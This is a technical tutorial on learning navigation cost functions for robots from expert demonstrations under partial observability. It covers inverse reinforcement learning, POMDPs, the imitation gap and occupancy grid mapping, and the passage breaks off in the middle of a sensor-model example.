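# Learning cost functions for robot navigation from expert demonstrations under partial observability

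## The problem and the concepts it uses

A robot that drives itself to a goal usually plans with a cost function, which assigns a number to every move the robot could make, such as a low number for a move along open trail and a high one for a move into a boulder. Planning software adds up the numbers along candidate paths and returns the path with the lowest total. Engineers can write the cost function by hand, or they can record an expert driving and infer a cost function that gives the expert's choices low costs, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Partial observability makes this harder because the sensors reveal only part of the terrain, so the software has to compare paths over ground that the robot has seen poorly or not at all.

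### A waypoint in tall grass

In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) tested hand-written and learned costs on a 1.6-kilometre course near Pittsburgh. Their robot was a Yamaha all-terrain vehicle with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It had to follow GPS waypoints 50 metres apart, using a map that reached 40 metres in each direction. The hand-written cost was an occupancy cost, which assigns a high cost to any patch of ground with something tall on it. One waypoint lay in tall grass. A vehicle of that size can push through grass, but grass reflects laser pulses much as a wall does. Under the occupancy cost, the vehicle never reached the waypoint, and the safety driver had to take over. Elsewhere on the course, the same cost made the vehicle detour around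 a patch of grass about 15 centimetres high.

Over the whole course, with the rest of the software unchanged, the safety driver intervened seven times with the hand-written cost and three or four times with each of three settings of the learned one. These are small counts from a single course, so the exact ratio means little, but the cause of the grass failure is clear and later papers describe the same problem. Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, call false alarms over tall but compliant vegetation a well-known failure of costs based on geometry. Gasparino, Sivakumar and Chowdhary (2024), in *WayFASTER*, likewise warn that hand-designed rules tend to raise false alarms where the shape of the ground is a poor guide to whether a robot can cross it, such as in tall grass. They also describe the opposite error on snow, sand and mud, which are often smooth, so a cost based on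 bumpiness is too low there.

Hand-written costs are still used, and they work well enough on some terrain. *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (Marsal, Picard and colleagues, 2026) blocks every cell that holds an obstacle higher than 30 centimetres and leaves the rest free. Using this rule, a real robot with lidar reached its goal in all nine runs among obstacles on open ground. In simulation, with lidar and with settings tuned to each scene, the robot succeeded in 27 of 30 runs on flat ground with scattered cubes, 21 of 30 among trees and rocks, and 17 of 30 once the scene also had hills and high grass that the robot could drive through. The hills and grass were added together, so the last drop may not be due to the grass. Still, a rule based only on height treats high grass the same as a rock.

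The obvious repair is to give grass its own, lower cost, but someone then has to choose a value that is right relative to the costs of a gravel slope and of another hundred metres of trail. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem for highway driving, where a driver weighs following distance, speed, pedestrians, the curb and the nuisance of changing lanes. They could both drive but did not believe they could write down the weights. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust such weights until the behaviour looks right.

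Driving data is much easier to collect than weights. Triest and colleagues trained their 2023 costs on about one hour of driving. They cut the recordings into 7.5-second windows and treated the end of each window as the goal, so the drivers didn't have to set goals. The 2026 system used about four hours of driving, or some 100,000 frames, from all four seasons. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) uses far more, 1,130 kilometres of GPS tracks from public sources. A GPS track shows where somebody drove but not what a sensor on the vehicle would have measured, so these tracks suit costs learned from overhead data better than costs that depend on the robot's own lidar.

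### States, costs and paths

The notation below follows Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov (2020), in *Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration in Partially Observable Environments*, with small simplifications.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | state | the robot's position, heading and speed; $x_t$ at time step $t$, $x_g$ at the goal |
| $u$ | control | a command to the robot, from a finite set $\mathcal{U}$ |
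| $f$ | dynamics | the known rule for motion, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$ |
| $z$ | observation | one sensor reading, such as a lidar scan; $z_{1:t}$ is every reading up to step $t$ |
| $m$ | true map | which states are free and which are blocked; the robot has no access to it |
| $c$ | stage cost | the non-negative number charged for taking control $u$ in state $x$ |
| $Q$ | cost-to-go | the lowest total cost of reaching the goal after taking control $u$ in state $x$ |
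| $\pi$ | policy | a rule that gives the probability of each control in each state |
| $\mathcal{D}$ | demonstrations | recorded expert runs, each with its states, controls, observations and goal |

Many planners work on a costmap, a grid around the robot that stores a cost for each cell. The robot can step from any cell to one of its eight neighbours, and the cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its steps. The standard search algorithm A* searches for the lowest-cost path by always extending the partial path with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* returns the lowest-cost path and usually leaves much of the grid unexplored.

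Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The straight route to the goal takes ten steps, four on trail and six through grass. The other route takes sixteen steps, all on trail. A trail step costs 1 and a grass step costs $g$. The cost-to-go is then $4 + 6g$ for the straight route and 16 for the other, so the planner sends the robot through the grass whenever $g$ is below 2. An engineer who treats grass as a wall might set $g = 100$, which makes the straight route cost 604, so the robot goes round. If there is no way round, it either stops or takes an absurd route.

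We can also use the example to infer costs from an expert's choice. An expert reaches the fork and drives straight through. If she was minimising cost, and if trail costs 1, then $g$ was below 2 for her. This choice bounds a number that nobody could have written down with confidence. IRL collects thousands of such bounds and finds a cost function that satisfies as many of them as it can.

### The learning problem

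Experts are inconsistent, so treating each choice as a strict inequality would be brittle. Wang and colleagues use a Boltzmann policy instead, which makes cheaper controls more probable without ruling out the others:

$$\pi_t(u \mid x_t; z_{1:t}, \theta) = \frac{\exp(-Q_t(x_t, u; z_{1:t}, \theta)/\alpha)}{\sum_{u' \in \mathcal{U}} \exp(-Q_t(x_t, u'; z_{1:t}, \theta)/\alpha)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the cost function, possibly the weights of a neural network. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how sharply the policy favours the cheapest control, and Wang and colleagues in effect fix it at 1. The cost-to-go comes from a shortest-path problem,

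$$Q_t(x_t, u_t; z_{1:t}, \theta) = \min_{u_{t+1}, \dots, u_{T-1}} \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} c_t(x_k, u_k; z_{1:t}, \theta),$$

in which the states obey the dynamics and the path ends at the goal, $x_T = x_g$. Learning means choosing $\theta$ so that the controls the expert actually took, $u^*_{t,n}$ at step $t$ of demonstration $n$, come out as probable as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_n} \log \pi_{t,n}(u^*_{t,n} \mid x_{t,n}; z_{1:t,n}, \theta)$$

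At the fork, with $\alpha = 1$ and a grass cost of $g = 1.5$, the route over grass costs 13 and the other costs 16. The expert's choice of the grass route then has probability 0.95 and adds about 0.05 to the sum. With $g = 3$, the grass route costs 22, so the same choice has a probability of about 0.002 and adds about 6. Training therefore lowers $g$ from 3 towards values that make the expert's choice more probable. It cannot determine $g$ precisely, because every value under 2 makes the same route cheapest. In general, many cost functions can explain the same behaviour.

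Under partial observability, the robot has only its readings so far, $z_{1:t}$, and not the true map $m$. So $g$ has to be a function of those readings: how high the lidar returns are in a cell, how they scatter, and whether there are any at all. A cell's cost can therefore change between steps 10 and 50, which is why $c_t$ has a time index. The second formula simplifies the problem by computing the cost of every future step from the readings available now, as though the robot would learn nothing more on the way. Planners built on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) account for what the robot may yet find out, but they need much more computation. Wang and colleagues make up for part of the difference by replanning. At each step, the robot takes a reading, updates the costs, recomputes the cost-to-go and executes the most probable control.

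Triest and colleagues (2026) address much the same problem six years later. They seek a cost function that depends on the observations so far and on the goal, and whose lowest-cost path is close to the expert's path. They assume that the expert's path was at least locally optimal. They compare whole paths, whereas Wang and colleagues compare single controls. Both groups split the learned function into one part that turns observations into a map and another that turns the map into costs.

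### Copying the actions instead

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a function from the robot's inputs directly to its controls, without a cost function. The expert's control serves as the correct answer for each input. This method can work well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) describes ALVINN, a 1988 system in which a neural network with five hidden units steered a vehicle using camera images of 30 by 32 pixels.

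They advise choosing whichever of the two methods describes the behaviour more compactly. For many manipulation tasks they favour cloning, because it is hard to say which features of a scene the reward should depend on, and because recovering a hidden reward adds complexity that may bring no benefit. They favour recovering the reward for a four-legged robot that chooses where to put its feet, because a cost that scores how stable a foothold is carries over to new terrain, while the pattern of past footsteps hardly does. They also cite a result that the two approaches can coincide under certain assumptions.

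Whether a robot should turn left at a given spot depends on everything between it and its goal, and a policy cloned from demonstrations has to learn all of that from examples. The cost of a map cell depends mostly on the cell and its surroundings, and a planner uses these costs to find a path. If the goal moves or the trail is blocked, the planner can use the same costs to find a new one. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, relay a similar argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that even a slight change in how the environment responds can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function behind it still applies. That holds as long as the preferences stay the same. A cost learned from a heavy all-terrain vehicle reflects that vehicle's size and power, and there is no reason to expect it to suit a delivery robot.

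Engineers can also inspect a costmap to see why a vehicle acted as it did. When the vehicle near Pittsburgh avoided the 15-centimetre grass, the costmap showed that the software had padded the patch until it counted as an obstacle. A cloned network that turns the wheel too early gives them nothing as easy to read. With a separate cost function, engineers can also add terms after training. On their vehicle, Triest and colleagues (2026) added a limit on lateral acceleration that was not part of the learning, and they switched on a near-infinite penalty for speeding that they had set to zero during training for stability. They list interpretability and the ease of adding safety constraints among the reasons the map-then-cost-then-plan design dominates in safety-critical work.

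### Where the formulation came from

Control theorists had studied the inverse problem as inverse optimal control since the 1960s, and Russell introduced it to machine learning in 1998. Work in this area mostly uses rewards to maximise rather than costs to minimise. A reward is a cost with the sign flipped, so the choice doesn't affect the discussion below. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms for picking one, the last of which needs only a finite set of recorded runs. They also noted the difficulty that this set is large and even includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal.

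Abbeel and Ng found a way to live with this. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where the features might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average, with later steps counting for less. If the robot's totals lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's totals $\mu_E$, then

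$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\| \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \varepsilon$$

for every weight vector of length at most 1. The robot does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, whatever that standard is, and nobody has to recover it. The number of demonstrations that suffices for the guarantee depends on how many features there are and has no dependence on the number of states, which matters a good deal on a large map.

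The argument holds only if the learner can compute the features and the state is known. Neither condition holds for a robot facing tall grass. By 2020 several groups had begun to learn costs from partial observations. In 2016, for example, Wulfmeier and colleagues fed streaming lidar scans to a neural network. Wang and colleagues built an explicit probabilistic map from the scans, updated it with each new reading, and computed the cost from the map. They trained both parts through a planner that searches only the promising region of the grid.

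Osa and colleagues observe that the design choices in imitation learning depend on one another and have no fixed order, but for navigation one order is natural. The engineer first establishes what the expert knew while driving and what the robot will know in the same place, because a driver who remembers yesterday's trail makes choices that no lidar scan can explain. The engineer then designs the map, including how it represents ground that the sensors have barely observed. It makes sense to choose the form of the cost function and the procedure for fitting it only after the map is designed. The recordings will lack some situations, especially crashes, so the engineer has to find a substitute for the missing data. The engineer then decides how much distance to keep from obstacles, what cost to assign to unseen ground, and which limits to enforce outside the learned cost. The last step is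 to test the result before the vehicle drives without a safety driver.

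## What the expert knew and what the robot can see

To learn costs from a recorded demonstration, the learner has to assume something about what the expert knew at the time. A detour may mean that she saw a ditch, or that she could not see the ground ahead and avoided the risk. Researchers use the term partial observability for several kinds of mismatch between what the expert knew and what the robot can see, and a method designed for one kind can produce wrong costs on data from another.

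### Three kinds of partial observability

With a shared partial view, the expert and the robot both see only part of the world, as when a driver steers from the robot's own camera feed. She acts on what she believes about the rest, so the learner has to reason about her beliefs as well as her costs. Henry, Vollmer and colleagues (2010) developed an early extension of IRL to partially observable environments, for a robot with limited sensing that had to move through simulated crowds the way people do.

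A privileged expert has more information than the robot will have. The expert may be a person who has driven the trail before or can see over the bushes from her seat, or it may be a planning program with the complete map. POMDP researchers call this information asymmetry.

In an occluded demonstration, the expert may have seen everything, but the learner's recording is missing part of what she did, because she passed behind a building or because the log lacks a field. Both Osa et al. and Arora and Doshi distinguish this case from one in which the expert's own view is limited.

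A paper's problem statement doesn't always make clear whether the expert knew more than the robot. Wang and colleagues set out to learn from the observations that the expert used, but in their experiments the expert was the A* algorithm running on the true map. The robot had a noisy lidar with a range of 2.5 cells on 16-by-16-cell maps and 10 cells on 100-by-100-cell maps. These demonstrations come from a privileged expert, because it could steer around obstacles that the lidar had not yet detected.

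An engineer can usually identify the kind of partial observability by asking who or what chose the path, from which inputs, and whether the log covers every step. Paths that enter a dead end and back out, slow at a blind corner, or detour to get a better look suggest an expert with a partial view, since a planner with the whole map has no reason to do these things. Jumps in the time stamps or a missing column in the log suggest occluded demonstrations.

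A statistical check can also detect a privileged expert. After the run, the engineer builds a full map of the site and trains two predictors of the expert's control at step $t$. One gets the robot's readings up to $t$, and the other also gets the cells that were still hidden at $t$. If the second predictor does better on new runs, the expert was using something that the robot's readings did not contain. A dataset can have more than one of these problems.

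### Fear of a collision or belief in an obstacle

Even when the expert and the robot have the same view, a choice made under uncertainty is hard to interpret. Suppose the expert can reach her goal by a short route of 4 moves or a long route of 7. She can see that every cell on the long route is free. The short route includes one hidden cell, which she believes is blocked with probability $p$. A move into a free cell costs 1 and a move into a blocked cell costs $l$, as in the simplest cost model of Wang and colleagues. Her expected costs are

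$$\text{short: } 3 + (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\,l = 4 + p(l-1), \qquad \text{long: } 7.$$

The expert takes the long route. If she was minimising expected cost, then $p(l-1) \ge 3$. A collision cost of $l = 31$ with $p = 0.1$ satisfies this, and so does $l = 301$ with $p = 0.01$, since $0.1 \times 30 = 0.01 \times 300 = 3$. Her choice of route therefore doesn't show whether she thought an obstacle fairly likely and feared it moderately, or thought it very unlikely and feared it about ten times as much.

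The difference matters when the robot uses the cost at a new site. Suppose it faces the same pair of routes there, and its own map gives the hidden cell a probability of 0.05. With $l = 31$, the short route has an expected cost of 5.5 and the robot takes it. With $l = 301$, the expected cost is 19 and the robot takes the longer route.

More choices of the same type don't help much. Varying the length of the detour until the expert is indifferent gives the exact value of $p(l-1)$, but the engineer still can't separate $p$ from $l$. Visible obstacles are more useful, because for them $p = 1$. If the expert takes a 50-move detour around a visible obstacle when the blocked route would have cost $3 + l$, then $l$ is at least 47, which rules out 31. A rock gives only lower bounds, since nobody drives into one on purpose, but tall grass can also give upper bounds, because the expert sometimes drives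 through it.

The engineer can also measure $p$ by counting how often cells that looked like this one turned out to be blocked, but this gives the expert's $p$ only if her expectations were accurate. The engineer could instead ask her, or record what she had seen of the place before.

Her willingness to look first is a third source of information. Suppose she can check the hidden cell for an extra cost $k$, then take the short route if it is free and the long one if it is blocked. The expected cost is $k + 4(1-p) + 7p$, which is below the long route's cost of 7 when $k < 3(1-p)$. This limit on $k$ depends on her belief but not on the collision cost. It is 1.5 moves at $p = 0.5$, 2.7 at $p = 0.1$ and 2.97 at $p = 0.01$, so in practice it can separate strong beliefs from weak ones but can't distinguish 0.1 from 0.01.

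Some methods treat the expert's model of the world as an unknown. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) assumes that an agent acts optimally according to its own internal model of the task, which may be wrong. *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* infers the environment's probabilities, assuming that the expert knows them. In the two-route example, this means fixing $l$ and solving for $p$.

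### Inverse reinforcement learning with beliefs

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, formalized the shared partial view. They assume that the expert acts optimally in a POMDP that is known except for its reward function, and they look for a reward function that makes her policy optimal. The known model includes her starting belief, so in the two-route example $p$ is given and only $l$ remains to be found. This removes the ambiguity, but an engineer would have to justify assuming that her starting belief is known.

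A belief $b$ is the probability distribution over the true state given everything observed so far. After control $u$ and reading $z$, Bayes' rule updates it:

$$b'(x') \propto P(z \mid x') \sum_{x} P(x' \mid x, u)\, b(x).$$

The state $x$ now has to include the map as well as the robot's position. The belief summarises the whole history, so the expert's problem becomes an ordinary planning problem in which beliefs take the place of states. Written with costs and without discounting, the lowest expected cost from belief $b$ is

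$$V(b) = \min_u \Big[ \sum_x b(x)\, c(x,u) + \sum_z P(z \mid b, u)\, V(b'_{u,z}) \Big].$$

The second sum runs over every possible next reading, each of which leads to its own updated belief $b'_{u,z}$. This term accounts for the value of looking and also makes the computation demanding. A map of 16 by 16 cells has $2^{256}$ possible layouts, or about $10^{77}$, and a general belief assigns a probability to each. Arora and Doshi note that solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard, so nobody expects a fast general algorithm for it.

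IRL adds another difficulty, because the learner has to compare the expert's policy with its alternatives. A finite, fully observed problem has a finite number of deterministic policies, but a POMDP has infinitely many because beliefs vary continuously, and the expert's policy has to do at least as well as the alternatives at every belief. Choi and Kim reduce the number of comparisons for an expert whose policy is available as a finite-state controller, a small graph in which each node prescribes an action and each observation leads to the next node. They compare the controller only with policies that depart from it by one step, and only at a sample of beliefs that the expert reaches.

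Results from POMDP theory reduce the number of rivals further. For a controller with two nodes, two actions and two observations, the simplest scheme needs 16 rivals, one based on dynamic programming needs 8, and one based on the witness theorem needs 4. With 10 nodes, 8 actions and 5 observations, the numbers are 8 million, 800,000 and at most 500, provided the expert uses all eight actions somewhere.

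Each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program then finds the reward function that maximises the total margin by which the expert beats the rivals, minus a penalty for large rewards that favours setting most of them to zero. If the expert is optimal, the true reward function satisfies all the inequalities, but other reward functions under which she is not optimal may satisfy them too.

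Nobody has a human driver's controller, so the second half of the method is more relevant to navigation. It works from recorded actions and observations. It extends Abbeel and Ng's approach, alternating between proposing a reward function and comparing the expert with the policies found so far. Each round requires solving a POMDP for the proposed reward function.

### An expert who knows more than the robot

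When the expert is privileged, more data does not close the difference between her behaviour and the robot's, because some of her choices depend on things that the robot cannot see. Researchers call this difference the imitation gap. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on training a student policy from a better-informed teacher, gives a sufficient condition for a gap of zero. Let $o^T$ be what the teacher observes and $o^S$ what the student observes. The condition is

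$$P(u \mid o^T, o^S) = P(u \mid o^S),$$

which means that the teacher's extra information has no effect on the choice of control once the student's observation is fixed. When the condition fails, two states can look the same to the student and yet call for different controls. The student has to respond to both in the same way.

The two routes show what this does to a learned cost. Suppose the hidden cell is blocked in one case out of ten, the expert has the full map, and her true collision cost is 1,000. She takes the short route nine times and the long route once, and never hits anything. All ten cases look the same to the robot, which has $p = 0.1$ each time. A Boltzmann policy with a temperature of 1 fits these choices best when it gives the short route a probability of 0.9. That requires

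$$7 - \big(4 + 0.1(l-1)\big) = \ln 9 \approx 2.2,$$

so $l \approx 9$. The learned collision cost is less than a hundredth of the true one, although every demonstration was perfect. With $l = 9$ the robot puts the short route at 4.8 and takes it every time. With the true cost of 1,000, the same route has an expected cost of 103.9. If the dataset happened to contain only the detours, the error would go the other way. The learner would conclude that $l$ is at least 31, when an expert who knew the cell was blocked would have made the same detour for any $l$ above 4.

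*Racing the Clock* (2026), a study of robots that search for objects, reports that two earlier methods, ADVISOR and A2D, both describe the imitation gap by averaging the expert's actions over whatever the student cannot observe. Here the average is a mix of nine short routes to every long one, and the cost function that best reproduces it differs from the expert's.

The example is harsher than most driving because the robot cannot see into the cell before entering it. A robot that replans and has some sensor range will often notice the obstacle and turn back, so it loses time but doesn't crash. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the most flexible version of the model correctly predicted 95.1% of the expert's moves on unseen 100-by-100 maps, so the hidden part of the map can have determined only a small share of individual moves. But *RAIL* warns that small errors at each step can add up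 to a large loss over a long run.

### Measuring the gap

In *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) trained the same learner on demonstrations from two experts. One task is a 14-cell maze in which the learner senses only the walls next to it, so six of the corridor cells look identical. The first expert had full information, while the second had the learner's partial view plus a memory with 15 internal states. Each expert supplied ten trajectories.

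The experts performed almost equally well, with average rewards of 48.22 for the informed expert and 47.83 for the one with the partial view. But a learner without memory earned 57% less reward when it learned from the informed expert than when it learned from the other. For a learner with ten memory states, the reward was 18% lower.

Their method looks for reward parameters $\theta$ and a policy $\pi$ that solve

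$$\min_\theta \max_\pi \; H(\pi) + R_\theta(\pi) - \bar{R}_\theta, \qquad H(\pi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(u_t \mid x_t)\big].$$

Here $R_\theta(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward and $\bar{R}_\theta$ is the expert's, computed from beliefs about where the expert was. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. $H$ is the causal entropy, which measures how random the controls are given only the present and the past. Among policies that match the expert's average reward, maximising $H$ selects the one with the most random controls, which adds as few other assumptions about behaviour as possible. Unlike causal entropy, the ordinary entropy of whole paths also depends on future states, which makes the optimisation nonconvex even in a fully observed problem with random outcomes.

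Partial observability makes the problem nonconvex again. If $\mu(x)$ is how often the policy visits state $x$ and $\nu(x,u)$ is how often it takes control $u$ there, then

$$\nu(x,u) = \mu(x) \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, \pi(u \mid z).$$

This constraint forces states that produce the same reading to share the same controls, but it also multiplies two unknowns, $\mu$ and $\pi$. Djeumou and colleagues handle the product by repeated linear approximation, which yields a local optimum. Each round solves a linear program near the current policy, computes how often the new policy visits each state, and keeps the new policy only if the true objective has improved.

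The new solver is faster than belief-based solvers on large problems but slower on small ones. In a pursuit game with 36,361 states, it produced a policy within the one-hour limit, while SARSOP, a well-known belief-based solver, did not. In the maze, SARSOP reached a reward of 47.83 in a quarter of a second, while the new solver took two seconds to reach 46.32 with ten memory states.

The method is called task-guided because the engineer can add a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In the maze, the rule was to never enter a trap, and the learned policy had to obey it with a probability of at least 0.9. With this rule, learning from the informed expert barely reduced the learner's performance. In another task, where the agent had to slip past two patrols, the learner succeeded only with a rule.

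*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a simulated Clearpath Warthog, a wheeled ground robot, in a village with roads, grass and gravel. A person gave ten demonstrations by remote control. The intended preference was road first, then grass, then gravel, but the demonstrations often crossed gravel. The model had 3,350 states. The robot could see four cells in each direction and identified the terrain correctly 90% of the time. Without a rule, the learned policy drove over gravel. With a rule to stay off gravel until the goal, again with a probability of at least 0.9, it drove around the gravel. The paper reports a 294% difference in total reward between the policies learned with and without the rule. The sentence giving this figure says the learner without the rule did better, but the plotted paths and the rest of the argument show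 the reverse.

Much of the success in these experiments came from the rule. It required staying off gravel, which is one of the preferences the learner was meant to infer, and in the maze it required avoiding traps, which is one of only three features in the reward. The experiments are good evidence that a correct rule can make up for unsuitable demonstrations, but weaker evidence that the method can recover a preference nobody has written down. The method also needs the transition and observation probabilities in advance, which an engineer has for a grid world but rarely for a forest.

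### Closing the gap

Memory helps when the robot could have observed the missing fact earlier. *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs* (2019) trains a belief module along with the imitating policy. On simulated locomotion tasks with partial observations, it substantially outperformed the same kind of imitation learning without the module. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) gives the student its observation history and has the teacher label situations the student got into. Those labels teach the student to recover from its own mistakes, but they still come from a teacher with privileged information, so they do not remove the gap by themselves.

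Memory does not help the student if the expert it imitates never looked around. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) includes a grid world that isolates this problem. The teacher sees all eight neighbouring cells, but the student sees only the three in front of it. The teacher's fastest route goes directly to the goal without turning, so the fastest demonstrations leave out the turns the student has to keep making to see what it is about to step into. In this world, the teacher has to change its behaviour before the student can imitate it. *RAIL* likewise trains teachers whose policies suit the student, and it reports a small imitation gap where leading methods leave a large one.

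*Racing the Clock* instead varies what the expert knows, comparing a planner that has full information about the objects with one that searches room by room under uncertainty. The same can be done when learning navigation costs. In simulation, the A* expert can plan on the map built from the robot's readings so far and replan as the map grows. A human expert can drive from the robot's camera feed instead of from the driver's seat. She will probably drive more slowly and take some wrong turns, but those turns can be explained from the robot's own information, as the learner requires.

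### Occluded demonstrations

Dropping the missing steps of a demonstration is easy, but it can distort the learned cost. Suppose the expert regularly drives along a gravel track under trees, where the learner can't observe her. The recorded total for gravel is zero, while any candidate policy that takes the same track has a large total. A learner that matches totals will infer that she avoids gravel.

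Bogert (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, tested two remedies. The simpler one counts features only in visible states, for the expert and the candidate policies alike. The other fills in the gaps by expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between guessing the missing data and refitting the model. Let $Y$ be the visible part of a run, $\tilde{P}(Y)$ its frequency in the data, and $Z$ one possible way to complete it. The estimated total of feature $k$ is

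$$\hat{\phi}_k = \sum_{Y} \tilde{P}(Y) \sum_{Z} P(Z \mid Y; \theta) \sum_{(x,u) \in Y \cup Z} \phi_k(x,u).$$

Each completion counts in proportion to its probability under the current reward parameters $\theta$. The learner refits $\theta$ to these totals and repeats. The procedure can settle on a poor solution, so Bogert recommends several restarts.

In one experiment, a person sorted balls into two bins, and a robot arm learned the task from recordings. Some balls were soft clay and needed a gentle grip, but the recordings did not show how hard the person squeezed. The only clue was that gentle grips took slightly longer on average. When the arm sorted 24 balls, the method that dropped the hidden steps damaged 11, and the method that counted only visible states damaged 5. Expectation-maximisation damaged none, the same as a control given the correct hidden actions. The test used a single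 set of 24 balls, but the damage matches the grips each method learned.

A vehicle that logs its own position and controls mostly avoids this problem. The problem arises when a robot learns by watching other vehicles, or when an engineer uses tracks with long gaps. The exact calculation is practical only for short gaps, because the number of completions grows exponentially with the number of missing steps. With ten hidden cells, eight possible moves and five missing steps, Bogert's formula gives $80^5$, or about 3.3 billion, completions. For longer gaps, Bogert drew a random sample of completions. The sampled totals were too noisy to show when the procedure had converged, so Bogert fixed the number of rounds by hand.

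## Building a map from partial observations

A lidar scan covers only what is in range and in view at that moment. A boulder that the robot detected ten seconds ago may be hidden behind a bush when the planner needs its location. The software therefore has to store a compact summary of the readings $z_{1:t}$ and compute the cost from it. The summary is usually a grid with a few numbers in each cell.

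### One number per cell

An exact belief over a map of $N$ cells needs a probability for each of the $2^N$ possible layouts. For a 100-by-100 grid that is about $10^{3010}$ numbers, which no computer could store, let alone update. Occupancy grid mapping, which Moravec and Elfes introduced in 1985, stores only $N$ numbers, the occupancy probability of each cell. It treats the cells as independent:

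$$P(m \mid x_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) = \prod_{j=1}^{N} P(m_j \mid x_{1:t}, z_{1:t}).$$

*Occupancy Grids* (2013), the online edition of an early paper by Elfes, defends treating cells as independent by arguing that one cell's state does not generally cause another's, and that the resulting maps are good enough for the tasks people use them for. The causal argument is weak, because cells can be correlated without one causing the other. *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* (2012) points out that a cell next to an occupied cell is much more likely to be occupied.

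Suppose a ten-cell stretch of trail is either entirely flooded or entirely dry, with equal probability. A grid that treats cells as independent stores 0.5 in each, so it gives a probability of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, that all ten are dry, when the correct probability is 0.5. If a reading then shows that the first cell is dry, the other nine stay at 0.5, even though they must also be dry.

The first of these errors does not harm a planner that adds up expected cell costs, because the expected value of a sum depends only on the individual probabilities. The second matters more, since the robot learns nothing about a hidden cell from its neighbours. *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* notes that a laser produces so many accurate readings that they quickly outweigh the wrong assumption, but this correction applies only to cells the laser reaches.

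### Adding up the evidence

The update for a single cell follows from Bayes' rule. Let $m_j = 1$ mean that cell $j$ is blocked and $m_j = -1$ that it is free, and leave the robot's known positions out of the notation for now. Then

$$P(m_j = 1 \mid z_{1:t}) = \frac{p(z_t \mid m_j = 1)\, P(m_j = 1 \mid z_{1:t-1})}{p(z_t \mid z_{1:t-1})}.$$

The same equation holds for $m_j = -1$, and dividing one by the other cancels the denominator. Taking logarithms gives

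$$h_{t,j} = h_{t-1,j} + \log \frac{p(z_t \mid m_j = 1)}{p(z_t \mid m_j = -1)}, \qquad h_{t,j} = \log \frac{P(m_j = 1 \mid z_{1:t})}{P(m_j = -1 \mid z_{1:t})}.$$

The number $h_{t,j}$ is the cell's log-odds, and each new reading adds to it or subtracts from it. The added term is awkward to compute, because the range that a laser beam returns depends on every cell it crosses. It is easier to go from the reading to the cell and estimate how probable it is that the cell is blocked, given this one reading. A function that does this is an inverse sensor model. Applying Bayes' rule once more turns the update into

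$$h_{t,j} = h_{t-1,j} + g_j(x_t, z_t) - h_{0,j},$$

where $g_j$ is the log-odds from the current reading alone and $h_{0,j}$ is the prior log-odds. Without the subtraction, the sum would include the prior again with every reading. For a cell outside the sensor's view, $g_j$ equals $h_{0,j}$ and nothing changes. The formula $1/(1+e^{-h})$ converts log-odds back to a probability.

Suppose a cell starts at 0.5, so its log-odds are 0. Two readings of 0.7 each add $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$, and the total of 1.695 corresponds to a probability of 0.845. A third reading of 0.4 adds $\ln(0.4/0.6) = -0.405$, which lowers the probability to 0.784. The three readings would give the same final probability in any order.

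Whether a reading raises or lowers a cell's probability depends on the prior. If the prior had been 0.2, the reading of 0.4 would have raised the cell's probability, because 0.4 is higher than the prior.

The derivation also assumes that, given the cell's state, a new reading is independent of the earlier ones. *Confidence-rich grid mapping* (2020) calls this the main incorrect assumption in standard grid mapping. The assumption would hold exactly if the calculation conditioned on the whole map instead of a single cell.

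### A sensor model with adjustable parameters

An engineer can set the inverse sensor model by hand, but Wang and colleagues learn it together with the cost. For beam $k$ with measured range $z_{t,k}$, let $\delta$ be the distance from the robot to the centre of the cell minus that range. Cells in front of the point where the beam stopped have a negative $\delta$, and cells behind it have a positive one. For the cells along the beam, the model is

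$$g_j = \begin{cases} \psi_k\, \delta & \text{if } \delta \le \epsilon \\ h_{0,j} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\psi_k$ is a learnable number and $\epsilon$ is a short distance, such as half a cell. With $\psi_k = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a prior of 0.5, a beam that stops after 4.0 cells has these effects:

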